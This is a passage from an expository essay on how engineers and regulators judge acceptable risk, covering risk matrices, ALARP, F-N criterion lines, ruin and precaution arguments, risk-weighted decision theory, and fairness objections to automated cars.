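Fault A causes by far the most injuries, and an engineer who follows the matrix would deal with it last. Somebody who thinks worse outcomes deserve extra weight might defend putting B ahead of A. But that reasoning doesn't justify putting C ahead of A, because C injures fewer people than A both each time and in total.

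Cox's most worrying result is about hazards that become rarer as they become more severe. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain it with a grid of the same kind. For example, let severity and likelihood each run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the line between low and high, and suppose they always add up to 0.75. Severity times likelihood is then at most 0.125 for every Medium hazard and more than 0.125 for every Low one. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of a Medium and a Low hazard the wrong way round, whereas tossing a coin would rank about half of them correctly.

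This pattern is probably common because, as Vatanpour and colleagues point out, safety work reduces the frequency of severe accidents first, so the remaining hazards tend to be either severe and rare or mild and frequent. A rule that makes catastrophic failures much rarer than minor ones would produce the conditions in which a risk matrix is least reliable. An analyst cannot easily correct for this afterwards because, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), the categories are too coarse to show how severity and likelihood are related.

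Vatanpour and colleagues looked for this problem in a risk matrix of twelve infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix still put the infections in a sensible order. The Epstein-Barr virus, rated Medium, had a calculated risk of 90 on their scale, and the highest risk in the Low category was 3. To produce a reversal, they had to add invented infections that fitted the pattern of the real ones. Risks within the Low category did, however, differ by a factor of 1,000. They conclude that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but shouldn't decide by the matrix alone.

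This is only slightly reassuring. None of the real infections fell in the two highest categories, so the test provides little evidence about catastrophes, and the researchers assigned the severity scores using their own judgment.

Defenders of matrices also blame bad design. Talbot, a risk consultant, complains that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper is a poor example. But bad design seems to be normal. The Journal of Petroleum Technology describes a review in which most papers had coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

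Better labels can fix part of this. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows each cell to show an expected rate of harm, such as 5.4 deaths and weighted injuries a year. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 people in total, in which labels that increase geometrically, such as 1, 10 and 100, helped people understand a matrix. But an analyst who puts an expected rate of harm in each cell is multiplying severity by likelihood again.

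Wall's more basic objection, in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (2011), is that severity and likelihood do not determine how much a decision-maker wants to avoid an outcome. The colours on a matrix add that judgment without any indication of whose it is. On this view, a Medium rating for an improbable catastrophe is somebody's opinion about how much catastrophes matter.

### Other rules for accepting a risk

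Every useful machine has some residual risk, the risk that remains after the chosen safety measures are in place. Engineers have several named rules for deciding when they can stop reducing it.

The first is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. Risktec, a consultancy, describes three regions of risk. The top region contains risks that nobody can justify except in extraordinary circumstances, and the bottom region contains risks so small that they need no further reduction. In the middle region, a company has to keep reducing the risk until further measures are impracticable or their cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

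"Grossly" makes this stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In the earlier example, a crude detector that kept the machine out of most of its failure region prevented 3.6 serious injuries per million trips. If society values preventing a serious injury at $1 million, an ordinary analysis would support spending up to $3.6 million on the detector. If a cost became grossly disproportionate only at three times the benefit, the company would have to spend up to $10.8 million. The figure of three is invented, and a regulator applying ALARP has to choose the real one. Towards the bottom of the middle region, a company can stop once the cost exceeds the benefit.

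Railway engineers in France developed a second rule, that a new system must be at least as good as existing ones. An automated metro, for instance, must be no more dangerous overall than a comparable existing metro. Like a positive risk balance, this rule compares total risk, so a new hazard is acceptable if improvements elsewhere make up for it. But the benchmark is another engineered system instead of a human driver, and it becomes stricter as engineers build safer systems.

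Minimum endogenous mortality, a rule from German railway engineering, starts with the death rate of the age group least likely to die. In developed countries this group is older children and young teenagers, about 2 in 10,000 of whom die each year. A new system may add at most a small fraction of that rate, usually a twentieth, or 1 in 100,000 per person per year. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* calculates that this extra risk throughout life would shorten the average life by about 11 days.

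This last rule sets a firm limit on the risk to each individual. A machine that exposes a passenger to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each year breaks the rule even if it saves thousands of other people. But in its basic form, the rule gives no extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. If a hundred people each face a risk of 1 in 100,000, the rule is met whether they would die separately or together.

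### Limits on accidents that kill many people

For large accidents, regulators draw a limit on the risk curve. The usual form is

F(N) = C / N^a

where F(N) is how often, per year, accidents that kill N or more people may occur. C is the limit for accidents that kill at least one person, and a sets how quickly the limit tightens as accidents get larger. With a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. With a = 2, it has to be a hundred times rarer.

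Britain's safety regulator treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Drawing a line with a = 1 through that point gives C = 0.01. The former Dutch criterion for hazardous sites had a = 2 and C = 0.001, and applied to accidents with at least ten deaths.

| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended with a = 1 | Former Dutch criterion, a = 2 | How many times stricter the Dutch criterion is |
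|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years | 100 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 2.5 million years | 500 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 million years | 1,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in a billion years | 10,000 |

Part of the gap arises because the Dutch value of C is ten times smaller, and the rest comes from the exponent, a. Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines* that when a = 1, every point on the line has the same product of frequency and deaths. A system that kills one person every ten years and one that kills 100 every thousand years would therefore either both pass or both fail. When a = 2, theSystem with the larger accidents can fail while the other passes.

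The exponent also affects how the permitted deaths are divided between smaller and larger accidents. If a site's risk curve lies exactly on a line with a = 1, accidents that kill between 100 and 1,000 people contribute as many expected deaths as accidents that kill between 10 and 100. With a = 2, they contribute a tenth as many.

Comparing a site with either line requires an estimate of its risk, and different models can give different estimates for the same plant. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* says that the Netherlands standardised its method because it considered comparable results more important than absolute accuracy. This treats different plants more fairly, but a limit of 1 in 10 million years then applies to the standard method's estimate, which may differ from the actual risk.

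### Two bad plants can make a good one

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that these limits can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. A risk curve fails if it crosses the line anywhere, so the verdict depends only on its worst point. Suppose the line is F(N) = 1/N. A plant with one possible accident, which would kill ten people and has a frequency of 0.11 a year, is just over the line and fails with 1.1 expected deaths a year, but a plant whose curve follows the line up to 1,000 deaths passes with about 7.5.

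The inconsistency appears when two systems are assessed together. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with the same line. One system has an accident that kills 10 people once every ten years, and another has an accident that kills 100 people once a century. Each is exactly at its limit. Together they should have twice the allowance, or 2/N. Their combined frequency of accidents with ten or more deaths is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 a year, which is 55 percent of the 0.2 limit. For accidents with 100 or more deaths, they reach 50 percent of the limit. The pair looks comfortably safe, although each system is still at its own limit.

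If both frequencies rise by half, each system exceeds its own limit by 50 percent, but together they reach only about 83 percent of the joint limit. A company with two intolerable plants could therefore make them tolerable by asking the regulator to treat them as one. In principle, an aircraft manufacturer could use a similar loophole by dividing one catastrophic failure condition into ten narrower ones and claiming a separate allowance of one in a billion for each.

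Expected harm avoids this problem, because the total is the same however anyone groups the plants.

A regulator can reply that the law decides what counts as one site, so companies cannot choose the grouping. This closes the loophole, though the verdict still depends on where the law happens to draw the site boundary. A better reply is that the line was meant only as an outer limit. A company whose risk is below the line must still reduce it as far as reasonably practicable, and the regulator can then look at the whole curve. People may also be able to agree that a certain accident must not happen more than once in 5,000 years without agreeing on how to weigh every possible death toll against every other.

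Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule that minimises expected disutility, which is average harm with each accident weighted by its severity. This rule can still penalise large accidents. If the weight is the square of the number of deaths, an accident that kills 10 people counts as 100 and one that kills 100 counts as 10,000. The first system in the example then scores 0.1 × 100 = 10 a year, and the second scores 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, which is ten times worse. The two together score 110, the sum of their separate scores.

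A person can want worse outcomes to be disproportionately rare and still multiply severity by likelihood, as long as they weight the severity and state the weight. They can't simply take that weight from psychology. In the model of human preferences that Wall recommends, people typically feel a loss in proportion to its size raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.8. A loss of 100 would then feel only about 10 to 40 times as bad as a loss of 1, so one accident with a loss of 100 would be better than a hundred accidents with a loss of 1 each. To justify a limit with a = 2, its supporters need a reason why the hundredth death in an accident is worse than the first, such as hospitals running out of beds or a town losing too many people to carry on.

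## The case against averaging ruinous losses

A ruinous loss is one from which there is no recovery. A town that loses too many people to carry on, for example, has no later good years to offset the loss. An average lets good outcomes make up for bad ones, and some critics of severity times likelihood think this makes no sense when one bad outcome would end all the good ones. They would reject a gamble that risked ruin even if its average outcome were excellent.

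### Repeated exposure

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) take the idea of ruin from gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses his whole fortune cannot return to the game. They warn against treating each risk as a one-off, because a chance of ruin that seems reasonable this year will seem just as reasonable next year, and anyone who keeps accepting it will eventually be ruined.

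If the chance of ruin is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − p)^n

With a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Chance of surviving 30 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 90% | 37% |
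| 1 in a million | 99.997% | 99.9% | 99% |

An average can keep rising even as ruin becomes almost certain. Suppose a gambler stakes everything she has in every round, with a 99.9 percent chance of gaining 1 percent and a 0.1 percent chance of losing it all. Her expected wealth rises by about 0.9 percent a round, so if she wants to maximize expected money, she should never stop. After 1,000 rounds, her expected wealth is about 7,700 times her original stake, but there is a 63 percent chance that she has nothing. After 10,000 rounds, she has about one chance in 22,000 of having any money. Her expected wealth is still higher than before, because she would be extremely rich in that one case.

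The average would be meaningful for a very large group of gamblers who played separately and shared their winnings, because one winner could repay everyone else, but a society that gambles with its own existence has no one to share with.

Someone who multiplies severity by likelihood can accept all of this arithmetic but reply that the severity of ruin should also include all the later years the society would have had. If the yearly chance of ruin stays at 1 in 1,000, the society will last about 1,000 years on average, and halving the chance would add another 1,000. Expected harm then gives a very strong reason to reduce the chance of ruin. It would still allow a society to raise that chance by a tenth if every year of survival became more than a tenth better. Taleb and colleagues would refuse this trade however much better those years became, but the fact that the risk is repeated doesn't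 by itself show that they are right.

They also argue that harm should be measured over the whole time it lasts. On this view, ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Multiplying that harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. Arnauld and Nicole said much the same about salvation. But if every option carries some chance of ruin, every option has infinite expected harm, and a machine that halves the chance looks no better than one that doubles it. That difference should matter to anyone who cares about ruin. If human operators had a 1 in 500 chance of causing it each year and a machine had a 1 in 1,000 chance, avoiding ruin would be a reason to automate.

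Taleb and colleagues also conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. This conclusion holds only if the exposure continues and the yearly chance of ruin doesn't shrink quickly enough. If that chance starts at 1 in 1,000 and engineers halve it every ten years, the chance of ruin over all future time is about 2 percent.

### When the average has no finite value

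Expected harm might not be finite. If the British limit for industrial accidents is extended with a = 1, a site exactly on that limit would have about 0.023 expected deaths a year from each tenfold range of accident sizes. If accidents could be of any size, the sum over all ranges would be infinite.

This is easy to fix for deaths, because the number of people is finite. Even if the line extended to 8 billion deaths, the total would be about 0.23 a year. The economist Martin Weitzman found a version of the problem that is much harder to fix.

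Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts from the fact that nobody knows exactly how widely outcomes vary. Suppose future incomes follow a bell curve, on which extreme outcomes are extraordinarily rare. An analyst has to estimate the curve's width from limited data, and should allow for it being wider than estimated. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a curve with fat tails, meaning that probability falls much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme. More data mostly improves estimates of the middle of the curve, because extreme events are so rarely observed.

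Weitzman then asks how much people today would give up to be sure of one extra unit of consumption in the future, which depends on how poor they expect to be. Under a common assumption about how people value consumption, which he uses for illustration, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much to someone living on 1 percent of today's consumption as it is to someone today. At 0.1 percent, it is worth a million times as much. If a fall to 0.1 percent were ten times less likely than a fall to 1 percent, it would still add ten times as much to the average. With fat tails, the probabilities eventually fall more slowly than the values rise, however much data the analyst has, so the average is infinite. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem.

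Limiting how bad a loss can get makes the average loss finite, but its size then depends on a number that nobody knows. Weitzman sets this limit as a minimum level of consumption, which he links to the amount people would pay to reduce the risk of a catastrophic end. If that amount is about 100 times yearly consumption per person, like the value economists usually put on a life, the minimum is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1 percent.

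Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that Weitzman makes an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Nordhaus (2010) explains that these conditions concern the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. For example, the tails have to be fat and the possible loss has to be open-ended. Weitzman himself says fat tails are much less of a concern if the uncertainty affects only a small part of what a society owns.

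The theorem therefore doesn't apply to most automation. Even the worst imaginable year for an automated metro would leave nearly all of a country's wealth intact. Where a failure could affect the whole society, Weitzman gives a good reason to distrust a single figure for expected harm. That isn't enough to reject every option with a fat tail, because keeping people in charge may have a fat tail too.

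### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

A person might also average the outcomes but give the bad ones more weight than their probabilities. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, a summary of her 2013 book, defends this as rational. The standard theory of rational choice uses only how good the outcomes are and how probable they are, and she adds the chooser's attitude to risk. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, her formula is

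value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

Here u is how good an outcome is for the chooser, p is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r expresses the chooser's attitude to risk. The chooser is certain to get at least the worse outcome, and r(p) is the weight she gives to the chance of improving on it. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary average. A cautious person might have r(p) = p^2.

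Suppose a system has a 99.9 percent chance of working and a 0.1 percent chance of ending in disaster. The cautious person gives the better outcome a weight of 0.999^2, or about 0.998, which leaves about 0.002 for the disaster, roughly twice its actual probability. The cautious person would therefore accept a disaster up to about 499 times as large as the benefit, compared with 999 times for someone who simply averages.

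This rule still averages. With r(p) = p^2, the weight on the worse outcome is never more than twice its probability. Of the two systems with equal expected harm, one has a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing one person, and the other has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100. The cautious person scores them at 0.19 and 0.20 deaths a year, so she barely prefers the first. A more cautious function, such as p^10, would weight the 1 in 1,000 chance at about ten times its probability, but a large enough benefit could still outweigh the disaster.

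Buchak mainly wants to show that people with these attitudes are rational. She doesn't argue that everyone should share them, so a regulator who adopted r(p) = p^2 for a whole country would have to explain why the public should be exactly that cautious.

Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that moral decisions should maximize expected value. He reasons that each decision belongs to a long series, and that all but the most risk-averse people would want the option with the highest expected value every time if they considered the whole series. Good and bad luck do tend to even out over many separate gambles, but only if the series continues. Repetition therefore justifies averaging only when people can recover from the losses, and it calls for great caution about losses they can't recover from.

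### When nobody knows the probabilities

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers what regulators should do when they can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for giving them probabilities. One rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the probabilities, B is the sensible choice. Gardiner, who builds on John Rawls, recommends maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case, when there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains he would give up, the other option could have an unacceptable outcome, and the threat is realistic.

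Sunstein mainly objects that regulators usually do care about the gains. He imagines a new technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or might cause a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would require banning it because its worst outcome is worse than that of a ban, even though most countries could easily absorb the loss. He also imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many serious but smaller hazards, some of which are 90 percent likely. If it spends heavily on preventing even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards that will almost certainly happen.

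He does defend maximin against the common complaint that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow it. That complaint relies on examples with known probabilities, such as turning down near-certain wealth because of a one-in-a-million chance of something terrible, but the rule is meant for cases where the probabilities are unknown. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule doesn't require giving up too much. Four years earlier, in *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) had called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, while allowing for exceptions.

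A broader ban on anything that might be catastrophic has a worse problem, which is that it can leave no option open. Sunstein points out in *The Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on every side, so a regulator who tried to take precautions against all of them would have to forbid every step, "including no step at all". For example, software running a national electricity grid might fail in a way that nobody has seen before and black out the country, but human controllers might do the same by mistake. The ban would rule out both, even though somebody or something has to run the grid.

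Sometimes a regulator can decide without probabilities. In one of Sunstein's examples, a safety rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth having because even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost. But when the possible harm runs from nothing to extinction, the range alone doesn't settle the decision.

### Minute chances of enormous losses

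Giving vast losses their full weight can let a tiny, speculative probability decide the result. Suppose a machine saves 1,000 lives a year, and someone suggests it has a one-in-a-trillion chance each year of causing human extinction. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the expected loss is 0.008 deaths a year, which is negligible. If extinction would also prevent the lives of ten quadrillion future people, the expected loss is 10,000 lives a year and the machine fails the test. Nobody can check either the probability or the number of future people, and a critic who has to concede a smaller probability can always make the machine fail again by assuming more future people.

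Philosophers call the general view behind this "fanaticism". Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* defines it in terms of gains: a tiny chance of a large enough finite gain, with nothing otherwise, is always better than a moderate gain for sure. The view sounds absurd, but the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended it at length in 2022, and there is a strong argument for it.

Beckstead and Thomas (2020) illustrate the argument with a story in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. On your deathbed, you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with ten times as many years and a 99.9 percent chance of working. You accept, and he keeps making the same kind of offer, each time with ten times the years and 99.9 percent of the previous chance. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for an inconceivably long life, with less than one chance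 in 10^21 of working, and you die shortly afterwards. Accepting all the swaps seems like a terrible mistake, even though each one looked like an improvement.

Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three possible responses, and none is attractive. The reckless response is to accept the final ticket. The timid response is to hold that, at some point, no increase in the prize could justify a slight drop in the chance of getting it. The third is to hold that every swap was an improvement and yet the final ticket is no better than the first, which means denying that a chain of improvements always leads to something better.

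The same choice arises for losses. A reckless person prefers 1,000 years of misery for certain to a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vastly longer misery. A timid person will, at some point, accept any increase in the size of a disaster in return for a slightly lower chance of it. A timid regulator could therefore approve a change to a reactor that made an accident slightly rarer and enormously worse. Beckstead and Thomas think that timidity about losses is, if anything, harder to defend than timidity about gains. They also show that Buchak's formula does not avoid the choice by itself. It changes the weight on a tiny probability, but a large enough loss can still dominate the calculation unless there is a limit on how bad losses can be.

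Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, would treat probabilities below a very small threshold as zero, whatever is at stake. The analysis would then ignore the extinction scenario above and favor the machine for the 1,000 lives it saves. But the result could depend on how finely an analyst divides the outcomes. An engineer could describe one kind of crash as a thousand slightly different crashes, each rare enough to ignore. Beckstead and Thomas repair this by adding the probabilities of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one, then comparing the total with the threshold. The repaired rule still behaves oddly near the threshold, where a tiny difference in probability can matter more than any difference in the number of victims.

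The repetition argument also applies to discounting small probabilities. Pruss (2022) thinks the biggest objection to discounting them is that they add up over a long enough run. Suppose a regulator ignores any chance below one in a million, and a machine has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a disaster on each day of use. The regulator would ignore each machine's daily risk, but a fleet of 1,000 such machines would reach 10 million days of use in about 27 years, with about a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster by then.

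A threshold therefore has to apply to a fleet's total exposure over its lifetime. At that scale, the catastrophes that engineers usually plan for seldom have tiny probabilities. Even a catastrophic failure condition that meets the FAA's limit can have about a 10 percent chance of occurring over the life of a large fleet. Discounting small probabilities might justify a regulator in ignoring a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction, but it would not justify ignoring a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic failure.

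People who want to avoid ruin at all costs also need a probability threshold. Taleb and colleagues say that some risks have a probability of practically zero, since life on Earth has survived billions of years of natural variation. Gardiner requires the threat to be realistic. Sunstein observes that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic is already a judgment about its probability.

### Ruin for whom?

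A fatal car crash is ruin for the person who dies but not for society, which carries on and can make cars safer. Even a year's deaths on US roads do not threaten the country's survival. Individuals accept small chances of their own death all the time, often for something as minor as a trip to the shops. Taleb and colleagues leave such gambles mostly to personal preference and reserve their rule for irreversible harm that could spread through a whole society or ecosystem.

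They therefore leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, though large amounts might be different. A reactor accident can be very severe, but experts have studied it extensively, and the damage is on a much smaller scale than the whole planet. Genetically modified crops do fall under their rule, because the plants can breed with wild ones and spread beyond anyone's control.

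That second verdict shows how much depends on judging the reach of a harm correctly, since something that can spread is not necessarily ruinous when it does. Sunstein says that genetically modified crops now look badly out of date as an example of a risk to avoid at any cost, and that strict regulation of them could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition.

Shared infrastructure is a more plausible source of ruin than cars. Taleb and colleagues describe how financial firms became increasingly dependent on one another before the crash of 2008. Years of calm data hid how easily one failure could bring down others. Software that ran a power grid or a payment network could create similar connections. But the financial system recovered from 2008, so even a failure that spreads worldwide may fall short of ruin. A day-long blackout is expensive and sometimes deadly, but people can repair the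 damage. A blackout that lasted for months could stop deliveries of water, fuel and food, as well as the crews and supplies needed to restore power.

Engineers can sometimes make ruin impossible, as Taleb and colleagues recommend. They could divide a power grid into regions that can disconnect from one another, and keep the equipment and staff to restart each one by hand. The automation might still black out a region, perhaps more often than before, but the other regions could send help. An analyst could reasonably compare that loss with the benefits by multiplying severity by likelihood, provided the regions could run separately in an emergency.

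## The case for asking who is exposed and on what terms

Suppose the grid software blacked out one region more often and all the others less. People in that region could fairly object, even if the country as a whole had fewer blackouts. They would be bearing more blackouts so that others could have fewer, and perhaps nobody asked them first. The lower total counts in the software's favour, but on this view it doesn't make the risk acceptable to the people who bear it.

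Small design choices in driverless cars can shift risk in the same way. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a car whose position in the lane leads, over millions of miles, to slightly fewer crashes for truck drivers than for drivers of small cars. A count of all crashes wouldn't show this difference. The paper suggests asking who benefits from a risk, who bears it and who decides. One person can fill several of these roles, as when a passenger benefits from a trip and bears some of its risk.

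### When one person may put another at risk

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, criticises the usual rule in risk analysis, which accepts a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total expected harm. He imagines a polluting factory in Sweden that passes this test. Its neighbours carry the whole health risk and get only a small share of the economic gain. The rule adds everyone's gains and losses together, so this unequal split doesn't affect the result.

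Hansson starts from your right not to be exposed to risk by other people unless something overrides that right. If only a benefit to you that outweighed the risk could override it, you could stop all the traffic in your town, because strangers' driving endangers you and does nothing for you. So he allows people to trade risks. You accept the risk from other drivers, they accept the risk from you, and everyone gets to drive. The trade can also be indirect. You might live near a factory whose products you never buy, while people near a distant factory breathe the fumes from making something you use.

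A trade that benefits everyone can still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class has safe jobs and another does all the dangerous work. The second class still benefits, but it is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. He therefore requires each risk a person faces to be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

For a pedestrian who never takes a robotaxi, the condition is easy to meet if the cars make it safer for her to cross the road. If they make it more dangerous, the company has to show that she gains in some other way, perhaps from cheaper deliveries, and that her share of the benefits is fair. Whether it can show this depends on how broadly it may define the "system". Almost any risk belongs to a system that benefits nearly everyone if the system is the whole economy, but if it is only the robotaxi service,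 one person who never rides could block the service. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and says that it needs more detail.

Respecting each person's claim can also lead to more deaths. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory and only one repairman can fix it. If he goes in, he has a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes. If the managers vent the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if they vent the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because sending him might be unfair and infringe his rights. It would make a difference if the repairman volunteered.

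### Before the harm or after it

The repairman has a much stronger objection than any single neighbour if what counts is the risk each person faces beforehand. But about ten neighbours will die if he stays out, and each will lose as much as he would have lost by dying.

This question divides contractualists, who hold that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In T. M. Scanlon's version, we compare objections one at a time, so a million small complaints don't together outweigh one large one. Frick (2015) argues in *Contractualism and social risk* that each person's objection should depend on her prospects before the outcome is known.

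One of Frick's examples is a virus that will kill a million children unless a government gives them one of two vaccines. The first is certain to save every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from the virus. Frick would choose the second because it looks better for every child before anyone is vaccinated. But about 1,000 children would then die, and each would have a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so someone who judges by the actual victims would choose the first.

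Frick's answer changes if doctors know in advance which 1,000 children the second vaccine will fail. Choosing that vaccine would mean certain death for those children, and their objection is enough to rule it out.

The same distinction applies to a machine's failure region. In the earlier example, two-thirds of the injuries the car causes occur on one trip in a thousand. Those trips might be the ones with a rare combination of rain and low sun, which could happen to anybody, or the ones on which the car meets somebody in a wheelchair, whom its cameras often miss.

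| Serious injuries per million trips | People drive | Machine fails in freak light | Machine fails near wheelchairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trips | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Trips that involve a wheelchair user | 10 | 6 | 4,000 |
| Other trips | 10 | 6 | 2 |

Both machines have the same expected harm. The first improves everyone's prospects, so Frick's view would allow it. The second makes the street 400 times as dangerous for wheelchair users, so they could reasonably reject it.

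*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) finds a dilemma in views of this kind. If the actual victims can object, the risks that most public policy creates become hard to justify. If only prospects matter, it is unclear how the view differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The table partly answers the second problem by showing that the two approaches agree when everyone has the same prospects but can disagree when prospects differ.

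But prospects depend on what somebody knows. An analyst might discover that the freak light mostly affects people who walk to work at dawn on streets that run east. The machine hasn't changed and the same people will be hurt, but those walkers now have worse prospects and therefore a new objection. A company could protect its licence by never doing the analysis, so a regulator who adopted Frick's view would have to require the analysis.

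*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that a view based on prospects can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should get compensation. If the gamble was good for everyone beforehand, it is hard to say what complaint the losers have. Yet most people would think much worse of a robotaxi company if it paid nothing to someone it injured. Money is a poor remedy for death, but a promise of compensation could be one of the terms on which people accept the risk.

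### Koopman's objections

Koopman has made three objections to judging driverless cars by total harm, some of them with the law professor William Widen. One is that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk to vulnerable people. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine cars that halve road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year, and 7,522 pedestrians were killed in 2022. On those figures, pedestrian deaths would rise to about 15,000 and all other deaths would fall from about 32,500 to 5,000. Somebody who drives and walks an average amount would be half as likely to die, while somebody who only walks would be twice as likely.

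The obvious objection to refusing these cars is that 20,000 more people would die each year. Koopman answers by treating safety as a list of conditions, including no substantive increase in risk for any identifiable group. Success on one condition can't make up for failure on another. He rejects giving pedestrian deaths extra weight in a single total, because one group's gains could still outweigh another's losses. But refusing a car because it fails one condition also implies a weight. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quote Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. A regulator who refuses that car implicitly counts each pedestrian death as more than ten occupant deaths.

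The term "identifiable group" also needs a limit. Suppose an automated car is 20 percent safer than human drivers for everyone, and an analyst divides the public into 50 groups, each of which would have had ten crashes with humans driving. Each group should now have eight on average, but by chance alone about nine of the 50 will have more than ten and will appear worse off. Koopman's condition works better for a few groups a regulator names in advance, such as pedestrians, cyclists and children, than for any pattern found later in the data.

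His next objection concerns driving that would be negligent if a person did it. Tesla had to recall software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Koopman and Widen imagine a study finding that rolling stops prevent rear-end collisions and make the roads safer overall. They think people would still consider a machine designed to break traffic law an unreasonable risk, and that a manufacturer who dislikes the law should lobby to change it. They write that "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and a human driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot use a good record as a defence.

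This argument is persuasive about who should pay, but less so about which machines to allow. A surgeon with the best survival rate in the country can be liable for one careless operation and keep operating, because her patients would do worse with anyone else. Similarly, a court could make a robotaxi company pay for every red light its cars run while the regulator lets the cars stay on the road. The case for withdrawing the cars is stronger if the company could have corrected the behaviour and chose not to.

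Koopman also objects when companies excuse a loss as a "rare edge case". He asks readers to picture a child on a sled in a crosswalk, hit by a robotaxi that had never been trained on sleds. The public won't care how rare sleds are if an ordinary driver would have stopped. He would judge each serious crash by whether a reasonable person would have avoided it.

A supporter of the total can reply that a very safe machine will have mostly strange accidents left, because its engineers have dealt with the common ones. Looking only at crashes that a person would have avoided also omits the crashes that the machine avoided and a person would have had. The method is therefore a poor way to compare machines with people, but a good way to find faults. American regulators already do something similar, generally ordering recalls over a particular defect or pattern of crashes rather than a high total.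 Slides by Koopman (2024) cite an investigation into Tesla that covered 956 crashes and 29 deaths and ended in a recall. The weakness, as Koopman says, is that a car with a high crash rate and no identifiable defect can stay on the road.

In his most extreme example, driverless cars cut deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children hit in school crosswalks by speeding cars that ran red lights. Most people would find this intolerable. But the example combines vulnerable victims with reckless driving, so it doesn't show which of the two matters more. Deaths that all have the same cause should also be unusually easy to prevent, so part of the outrage would be at the company for failing to prevent them.

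### Negligence and the careful driver

American negligence law has a formula for that last complaint, and it multiplies likelihood by severity. In 1947 a federal appeals court considered a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner had a duty to take a precaution if

B < P × L

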